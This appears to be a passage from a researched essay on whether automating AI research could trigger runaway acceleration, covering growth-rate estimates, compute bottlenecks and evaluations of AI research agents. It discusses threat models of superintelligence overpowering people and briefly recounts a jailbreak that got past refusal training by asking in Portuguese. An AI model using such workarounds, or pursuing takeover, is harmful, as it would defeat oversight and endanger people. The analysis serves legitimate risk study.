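Growth also makes errors more serious, because a fixed safety factor that is generous at the start can soon be too small. If a bridge engineer underestimates a load by half, a safety factor of two is just enough. But if developers expect a dangerous capability to double every six months and it doubles every three, it will be four times as great as they expected after one year and 16 times as great after two.

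Errors can also be large when people don't fully understand what they are building. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test that released about three times the expected energy because its designers wrongly thought one form of lithium in it would be inert. An aircraft's safety factor of 1.5 would not have covered that mistake. Engineering practice therefore supports larger margins when less is known.

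### Space probes, reactors and computer security

Yudkowsky and Soares use engineering for another purpose in their 2025 book, which is to argue that controlling a superintelligence would be extremely difficult. *IABIED Book Review* summarises their comparisons:

- Space probes face conditions that engineers can't fully reproduce on Earth, and a fault is often impossible to repair after launch. Developers can likewise test their methods only on AI that is too weak to overpower people.
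- Nuclear reactors are complicated, can run out of control faster than operators can respond, and have a narrow margin between working and failing.
- Computer security has to withstand an intelligent opponent who is looking for flaws. With a superintelligence, the opponent could be the system itself.

They also take a lesson from Chicago Pile-1, which had no containment building and few of the rules a modern reactor would have. In their view, Fermi avoided disaster because he understood the physics, and inspectors would have been little use if nobody had understood it. That seems right, but understanding the physics did not make backup protection pointless. The pile had an automatic safeguard, and *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* recounts that on the morning of the experiment, an instrument triggered an emergency rod and shut the pile down before it reached criticality.

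The space probe analogy assumes there is only one chance. Adler notes in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book does not call the problem impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could solve it by trial and error if they could survive the errors, as the pioneers of flight learned from crashes that killed some of them.

Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers can test and correct AI step by step. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, suggests using current systems to make the next ones safer, then repeating this with each generation. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on their book's website, that an AI people can safely test is in a different regime from one that could kill them. Kraus doubts that the two regimes are so sharply separated, and suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares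 assume a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans.

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book critically, makes a similar objection in the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She thinks AI could surpass human experts over a wide range of abilities and still be unable to take over the world, partly because the biological engineering in the book's scenario might need many slow experiments. People could learn from such systems' failed attempts.

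Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example of a safeguard that failed without any jump in ability. Companies trained early chatbots, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and users found in 2024 that asking in Portuguese helped get round the training. But the example also supports their critics, because people noticed the failure and survived to fix it.

Step-by-step correction could achieve more the longer AI stays in the range where its failures are survivable. A commenter on *The Problem* estimated that three years of working with AI near human level would make a takeover about three times less likely. The figure was a personal judgement, but it is reasonable to think that more time would reduce the risk. If AI passed through the same range in three weeks, developers would hardly have time to finish one round of tests, and the comparison with a space probe would fit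 much better.

*IABIED Book Review* reports a further objection, that neural networks are more forgiving than rockets. Researchers can often swap nearby layers of a language model with little loss of performance, while swapping a rocket's parts would make it fail at once. This shows that models tolerate some kinds of damage, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model has the goals its developers intended, since a robust system could reliably pursue the wrong goal.

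### From a mechanism to a number

People can trade comparisons like these indefinitely. Kraus notes that Yudkowsky and Soares list ways in which superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which cannot copy or improve themselves. He replies that nuclear weapons descend from lethal explosives, whereas AI so far descends mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. Both observations are true, but we can't derive a probability from either.

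Analogies are more useful for suggesting a mechanism to look for. The pile gives us reason to find out how strong the feedback in AI research is and which slow steps it depends on, and evolution gives us reason to monitor abilities that nobody is trying to improve. But Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of his pile, rather than relying on an analogy. One reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* objected that the story contained nothing Hanson would have disputed, and another that Yudkowsky had not yet produced a model that could quantify his prediction. Economists' growth models now offer a rough equivalent of k in r, the returns to research, but its value has to come from data on AI research rather than from analogies.

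## Whether research returns are high enough for acceleration to sustain itself

Once AI does the research, each software improvement adds research capacity, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. Progress speeds up only if the first effect is larger. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an imaginary field where all progress comes from writing papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers.

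If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months for it, and the third takes 18 papers and four and a half months. If the second doubling takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before.

If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last while the workforce only doubles, r, the returns to research, is about 0.6. If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, r is about 1.7. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. People disagree about whether r is above or below 1 for real AI research.

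### Estimates from past research

Economists estimate r by dividing how fast a technology improved by how fast research effort on it grew. If research effort doubles every five years and the technology's efficiency doubles every ten, r is 0.5.

The best-known work of this kind is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It found that steady progress has required more and more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues put r at about 0.32 for the whole US economy, according to *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress. At that value, doubling all the research ever done raises productivity by only about 25%. Epoch AI got an r of 0.25 when it repeated the analysis.

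Individual technologies can differ greatly from the average. The table gives central estimates from Epoch AI and, for AI chips, from Davidson's earlier work.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
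| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |
| AI chips, 2006 to 2022 | 5 |

The chess estimate uses the best data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test proposed changes and estimate how much each new version improves its play. Epoch AI converted these gains into equivalent amounts of computing time and measured research effort by the number of tests. The result was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors are normally distributed, the true value has about a one in eight chance of being above 1.

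For the other four software fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years and a count of people publishing papers. All four central estimates are above 1, but none is significantly so. The range for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The relevant kind of efficiency is how much compute a trained model needs to run, but some of the estimates measure other kinds. The image recognition data measure the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how many examples a system needs.

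Eth and Davidson adjusted these figures. They thought r might be up to twice as high after counting improvements that developers make after the main training run, and perhaps twice as high again because better software also gives AI new abilities. Their best guess was then 1 to 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips.

Each adjustment is about as large as the gap between the original estimates and the threshold, so the final range depends more on judgement than on data. The range also covers very different speeds of progress. If the first doubling of software takes a month and researchers never duplicate each other's work, five doublings take 31 months when r is 0.5 but less than three months when r is 2.

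In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%, if people do nothing to slow it. They put the chance at about 65% for the chip technology loop and 80% for the chip production loop. The loops' r values add together, so they put the chance of acceleration with all three running at about 90%.

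### Why the data are weak

Research effort and computing power grew together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to software progress. Suppose software efficiency, the number of researchers and the supply of chips all triple every year. The researchers' ideas might account for all the progress, or most of it might have depended on the larger experiments that more chips allowed. The historical record would look the same either way, but AI researchers could keep up the pace on a fixed stock of chips only in the first case. Eth and Davidson add that each increase in computing power may have given researchers a fresh set of easy ideas to find, and this would stop if the hardware stayed the same.

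Research effort is also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, first measured it by counting published papers. This gave central estimates of research returns above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, with language models highest. But counting papers about language misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" used in today's language models, which owe a lot to work on image recognition.

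They then tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its computing power about 3.7-fold. Computing power took roughly two thirds of research spending, so they gave it two thirds of the weight, which makes research effort grow about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, so r comes out just below 1. This measure leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r.

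If computing power stays fixed, only the third of research effort that comes from labour can grow. Ho and Whitfill so divided their estimates by three as a baseline, which put all of them below 1. Eth and Davidson only halved theirs to correct for the same problem. Much of the disagreement about r therefore concerns how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, which historical growth rates cannot show.

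### How fast AI software improves

Estimates of r also depend on how fast software has improved, and researchers disagree about this too. They usually measure the fall in the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues collected several estimates. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that efficiency tripled each year in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from text. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimated a 3.5-fold gain a year for the whole development process. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that pretraining improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Ho (2026) estimated a tenfold gain a year for the whole process.

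The estimates differ partly because not all of them include later training stages, which have added a lot to recent models. But the range is still very wide. Efficiency doubles about every 20 months if it grows 1.5-fold a year, and in less than four months if it grows tenfold.

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually calculate it as the improvement that extra computing power doesn't explain. This works only if better algorithms help equally at every scale, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that they don't. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals computing power multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or computing power, whichever is smaller. If computing power is 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising efficiency further to 1,000 adds nothing. In that case,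 past data would show rapid algorithmic progress, but the progress would stop soon after the supply of chips stopped growing.

They also suggest a less restrictive explanation. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because their companies kept buying more chips. An AI with a fixed supply of chips might look for different algorithms.

### Measuring each part of the loop

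Cunningham and colleagues broke the feedback into effects that researchers could measure separately. Their paper is dated 15 September 2026, although two of its authors had already discussed it in a METR note on 22 July. In its main loop, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. They describe the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

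- The return to research, which is r by another name. They set it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On their estimate, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- The response of research effort to capability. They had almost no direct evidence for this, so they calculated how large it would have to be.

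For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive. At that rate, a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, which is just enough to make the next doubling of efficiency as quick as the last. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

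For comparison, they estimated how much recent models had helped. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by about half, but research effort would need to double for acceleration to sustain itself.

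Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, which would make the shortfall larger. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If engineers worked 1.5 times as fast as at the start after the first ten points, and four times as fast as at the start after the next six, the gain was about 4% a point in the first stretch and 18% a point in the second. The average would still be 9%, but the loop would already have passed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues thought the gain per point was probably increasing and that self-sustaining acceleration was possible in the near future, but they did not claim that the loop had already passed the threshold.

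Their threshold also depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right. The table repeats their calculation with the other estimates, keeping the assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Return to research | Gain in research needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
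| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| Ho | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If Ho's figure is right, a response of 9% would be enough for acceleration to sustain itself. That isn't good evidence that it already does, because research effort has probably grown more than threefold a year recently and the 9% is probably too high. But it shows that the conclusion "not yet" is too uncertain to rely on heavily. In its note, METR called the calibration "very loose" and could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

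METR called the effect of more capable models on the speed of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating part of this effect from spending, since a company that spends well pays for each input in proportion to that input's contribution. Older data imply that one point on the index is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI researchers. By that measure, a point would add 15% to total research effort only if running AI researchers took up at least half of a company's research spending. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, though OpenAI has reported that the part of its research compute used to run coding models rose 100-fold in six months.

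There is also some direct evidence that AI agents run out of research ideas quickly. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending, whereas the returns to spending on people fell much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run on one narrow task, so better agents or a different problem could produce different results.

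Acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose that two steps in training a model each use 1 unit of computing power, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total falls from 2 units to 1.01, and further work on the same step can save at most another 0.01 units. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration that stops in this way a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

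### The time each round takes

If r stays above 1, the standard growth equations predict that capability will become infinite by a particular date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord argues that this happens because the equations leave out generation time, the delay before one improvement can contribute to the next, so improvements compound infinitely often in any period. Real feedback arrives in steps. For example, when a microphone picks up its own amplified sound from a loudspeaker 30 metres away, the volume jumps about every tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel back.

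Steps in AI research can last months. Suppose every round takes three months and adds the square of the current capability, which is a very generous assumption. Capability starts at 1, so the first round adds 1 and the second adds 4. Compare this with a loop whose first round also takes three months but whose later rounds each take half as long as the one before. To keep this second loop weak, suppose each of its rounds adds only 1.

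| Rounds completed | Fixed loop: time passed | Fixed loop: capability | Halving loop: time passed | Halving loop: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 2 | 3 months | 2 |
| 2 | 6 months | 6 | 4.5 months | 3 |
| 3 | 9 months | 42 | 5.25 months | 4 |
| 4 | 12 months | 1,806 | 5.63 months | 5 |
| 5 | 15 months | 3.3 million | 5.81 months | 6 |

The fixed loop grows far faster than an exponential but never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. The matching differential equation would give infinite capability after three months, by which time the loop has completed one round and doubled capability.

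The halving loop's infinitely many rounds take only six months in total, so capability passes every finite level before the six months are up, even though the loop looks weak in the table. This requires impossibly fast research. In the twentieth round, the AI would have about 15 seconds to design, build and test its successor.

If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, however short, capability cannot become infinite in finite time. It may not do so even if the rounds shorten towards zero. If the first round took three months and later rounds took a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time would still grow without limit.

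Eth and Davidson argued that training runs could keep getting shorter, because a company can use some of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. Ord expects the length of runs to reach a minimum. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it, are already very short, but he thinks they affect too little of the system to keep improving it for long by themselves.

A floor on the length of each round still allows a lot of progress. If each round improves capability by 20%, four rounds a year roughly double it. If AI shortens the rounds from three months to one week, the same 20% per round gives about a 13,000-fold improvement in a year. Growth is faster than exponential while the rounds are getting shorter, then exponential at a much higher rate until something else limits it. Ord considers a path like this quite plausible.

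Human population growth accelerated even though generations did not get shorter. Davidson and colleagues note that the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and that the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More children survived, partly because larger populations found better ways to produce food. Growth then slowed, although extrapolating the shortening doubling times would have predicted an infinite population.

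An estimate of r above 1 is evidence of acceleration now, but whether the acceleration continues depends on how r and the generation time change later. Near the threshold, a small difference in either can also change the outcome, and current measurements are much too rough to detect such a difference.

### What researchers could measure

The most useful missing number is how much a more capable model adds to research when staff and computing power stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring this with a randomised trial. For example, an AI company could give some research teams its newest model and others an older one that scores four points lower. To meet a threshold of 15% a point, the new model would have to add as much to a team's research as a 75% increase in its staff and computing power together. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the gain per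 point was rising.

Ho and Whitfill suggest another experiment, which would assign computing budgets to researchers at random and compare how much each group improves its software. This would help separate the contributions of people and computing power, which is not possible with the historical data. Such trials would be expensive. As a cheaper first step, Cunningham and colleagues recommend asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

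The companies already have some of the other data, including how much they spend on each research input and how much computing power they have used for training since 2024. Ord also wants governments to consider requiring them to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training by trial and error. Two companies could have equally strong feedback but very different generation times. If one needed three months for each round and the other needed a week, the second could complete 13 rounds before the first finished one, and outsiders would have far less time to respond to it.

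## Whether compute, experiments and human judgement hold the process back

Even if r is above 1, progress could stall on some part of the work that AI can't speed up. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 90 for work that AI can do and 10 for work that only people can do. If AI does its part 100 times as fast, that part takes 0.9 days and the whole project takes 10.9, so the project is only about nine times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table gives the overall speed-up for other combinations.

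| Share of the work AI can do | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI is fast, further speed helps little unless AI can also do more of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both kinds of improvement. Over time, the same chips do more research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. In the table, if AI does 90% of the work and is already 100 times as fast, making it instantaneous speeds up the project by less than a tenth, but raising its share to 99% speeds it up more than fivefold. A company could therefore see modest gains for years and then a sharp acceleration as AI took over the last few tasks.

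Even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of research into one. Researchers can also sometimes use less of whatever is scarce, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same slow steps in the same amounts.

### Whether researchers can make up for scarce chips

An AI company needs chips to run its AI researchers, run their experiments and train new models. Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of chips for any of these uses as a possible bottleneck. Most of the debate is about experiments. If the supply of chips stays fixed, a much larger AI workforce has to share the same computing power. It might still make faster progress by choosing experiments more carefully and learning more from each.

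Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power, and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, researchers and computing power are substitutes, and adding researchers keeps helping even if the number of chips never changes. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed number of chips sets a ceiling on what any number of researchers can achieve.

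The next table shows the factor by which research effort grows when a company adds researchers but no chips. It uses economists' standard formula, with equal weight on researchers and computing power.

| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | None |

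If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is a little below 1, progress cannot accelerate forever, but it can still speed up a lot before its pace reaches a limit. At 0.5, adding even a huge number of AI researchers would make little difference.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for a software intelligence explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates under the usual condition that r is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort eventually stops growing, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu considered fairly implausible.

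They estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each of the 27 observations, which covered one company in one year, they estimated the number of employees, their average pay, the price of renting chips and the computing power used for research.

Computing power became much cheaper relative to pay over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In the simpler version of the model, this implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between researchers and computing power, which suggests they are good substitutes.

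That version leaves out the growth in model size. Researchers may need to run experiments on models nearly as large as the best ones, and each such experiment now takes vastly more computing power than it did in 2014. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which counts how many of these experiments a company could run. Although chips had become cheaper, the cost of one such experiment had risen faster than pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers could not replace experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in economic theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

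The two answers are very far apart, and the data are too weak to choose between them. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company and every year, so the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data. Yet the second version is supposed to measure the effect of changes in that number. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

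The first estimate is fragile too. Calculating the price of computing power differently lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1, though the difference from 1 was not statistically significant. The estimate also assumes that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025. The data therefore describe companies with at most a few thousand people, and millions of AI researchers might not use computing power in the same way.

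### Cheaper experiments and shorter training runs

In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson argue that AI researchers could work around a fixed supply of chips. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments that involve training such a model.

Whitfill and Wu's second version implies that more efficient algorithms would not ease the limit on experiments. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, an experiment of a given size needs a tenth as much compute, but the company can also train a leading model that is effectively ten times larger on the same chips. An experiment at the same fraction of that model's size needs as much compute as before. The efficiency gain therefore helps only if researchers can keep learning from small models as the gap in size between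 those and the leading models grows.

Eth and Davidson think compute, experiments and human judgement might hold the process back. However, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. Whitfill and Wu's model allows for this kind of extrapolation, but a fixed ability to extrapolate would raise the limit on progress without removing it. For progress to go on accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict how large ones behave.

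One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that findings from small models can be difficult to apply to larger ones. Favaro and Clark's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company had a group of Claude agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A single case can't show how often small experiments mislead, though it is what we would expect if some ideas need testing at full scale.

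Eth and Davidson also expect AI to get more out of each experiment. It could find bugs before a run begins, stop the run as soon as the result is clear and compare the outcome with every earlier one. Researchers could also focus more on methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts and software tools around a model. Eth and Davidson accept that relying on these methods could slow progress substantially.

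OpenAI's response to a recent safety restriction suggests that its chips are already scarce. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that on 7 August it restricted research on its new model, Astra, to more secure computing environments. In the following week, the number of chips used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved other models onto the freed chips quickly enough to offset about 85% of the fall. They evidently had other experiments they wanted to run, although we can't tell how valuable these were. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

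Training time is a separate constraint. Eth and Davidson imagine a company whose training runs take two months and whose training becomes 30 times as efficient. It could use a factor of three to finish in 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. They point out that companies choose how long a run lasts, and would have strong reasons to shorten it if progress were so fast that models went out of date within weeks. They conclude that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent one, but they call both this and the effect of scarce experiments open questions.

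### What the laboratories report

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warn that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

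The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff report comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. They compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, with what they would have produced without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's evidence on earlier models, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. METR also thought that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

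Anthropic estimates that AI completed 26% of its research and development in August with only high-level supervision. This figure is closer to a measure of research than the share of code written by AI is. But it is the company's own rating, and we can infer little from it about the pace of research, since AI could take over a quarter of the work without removing the slowest steps.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

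AI agents have become a large part of OpenAI's research. In mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, whereas before June they had worked less in total than people did. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. The agents have also removed some bottlenecks. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell so far that one team stopped.

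The agents still need a lot of help. Over about six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. These figures give some support to Naam, who reads such data as evidence of gradual progress. But OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since records began in January 2025, though they had much more computing power too.

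All these figures come from companies that choose what to measure and publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says public knowledge about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. It concludes that the existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast this automation.

### Task length and benchmark scores

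Outside measurements mostly concern what models can do, and the best known is METR's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. According to Anthropic, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

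Anthropic says the length of tasks that AI models can complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. If that continued, then sometime in 2027 models would manage tasks that take a person weeks. But METR's tests of this are reaching their limit, which makes it harder to tell whether progress is accelerating. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks that take a person "at least" 16 hours, which was near the most it could measure without new tasks.

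A 12-hour time horizon is also easy to misread, because a model that fails half the time at 12-hour tasks can't simply replace a researcher for 12 hours. Tasks with a clear goal and a way to score the answer leave out much of the judgement that a research project needs.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is less likely to hit a ceiling than a single benchmark, because it draws on many benchmarks and can still distinguish between models that have mastered some of them. But it measures only how capable models are, and the same gain could come from AI's research, people's research or more chips. A faster rise in the index could therefore reflect a strong feedback loop or higher spending by companies.

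### Faster coding and faster progress

A company can write code much faster without making progress at the same rate. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by how many pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) each engineer got merged per month. It gave its engineers AI coding tools without usage limits, so the tools had an unusually good chance of succeeding there.

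He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI. To account for other changes at the company, they used a comparison group of developers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI, then grew with experience, doubling after roughly nine months of use. The company as a whole approached its target in the tenth month.

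By then AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. If the job had consisted only of writing code, AI would have raised output far more than twofold. Under Amdahl's law, output doubles if AI makes half the job instantaneous and leaves the other half unchanged. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how much faster a company is working.

The extra code also had to go through review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated tools soon reviewed more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed or had to fix, so there was no obvious loss of quality. But they caution that merged pull requests are only a proxy for productivity. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of its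 effect is uncertain.

AI helped mostly with newer code and barely with older systems. AI laboratories may benefit more, since much of their code is recent and their engineers know the tools well. But Anthropic's engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a constraint, and its staff generate more ideas than the company can pursue. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer check each proposed change before it is merged. Looking back at past incidents on its website, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them, so it relieves people of only part of the work.

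At Anthropic, code per engineer has grown eightfold and research staff say they produce about four times as much, while METR estimated in November that its benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. These figures cover different periods and measure different things, so they can't be compared exactly, but they are consistent with a process in which gains shrink as they pass through slower steps. Still, 1.9 times is a large increase for a process that involves so many people, and it could grow as AI takes over reviewing and other remaining tasks.

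### Research judgement

Deciding which question to ask, or when to abandon an approach, may be harder to automate than reviewing code, which is a well-defined task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an AI agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not find the answer online. Researchers who had written the paper, and had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's attempt.

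They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training examples. For each paper, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run AI models, and chips for experiments.

The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one technical problem, a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered this part of an advance survey had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

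The two papers received scores of 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The reviewers thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents tested these on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them quickly and settled for weaker claims. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. Both left more than half of their AI budget unspent.

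The agents also failed to act on good advice. They sent drafts to an AI reviewer, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than rethinking the research. They had enough time and money to start again, as a human researcher might have done.

Kirgis and colleagues also gave the second question to a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, and saw most of the same failures. This agent used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, which left little to test the best one properly. It did find and use a real-world dataset, which the earlier agent had hardly done.

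Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the attempts. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan helped lead the study, which discloses that members of its core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team reduced the risk of bias by publishing the reviews and many of the records, and by including collaborators who disagreed with them. The scores were also so low that a slightly more generous reviewer would not have changed the result. But Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose AI research abilities the company had deliberately limited.

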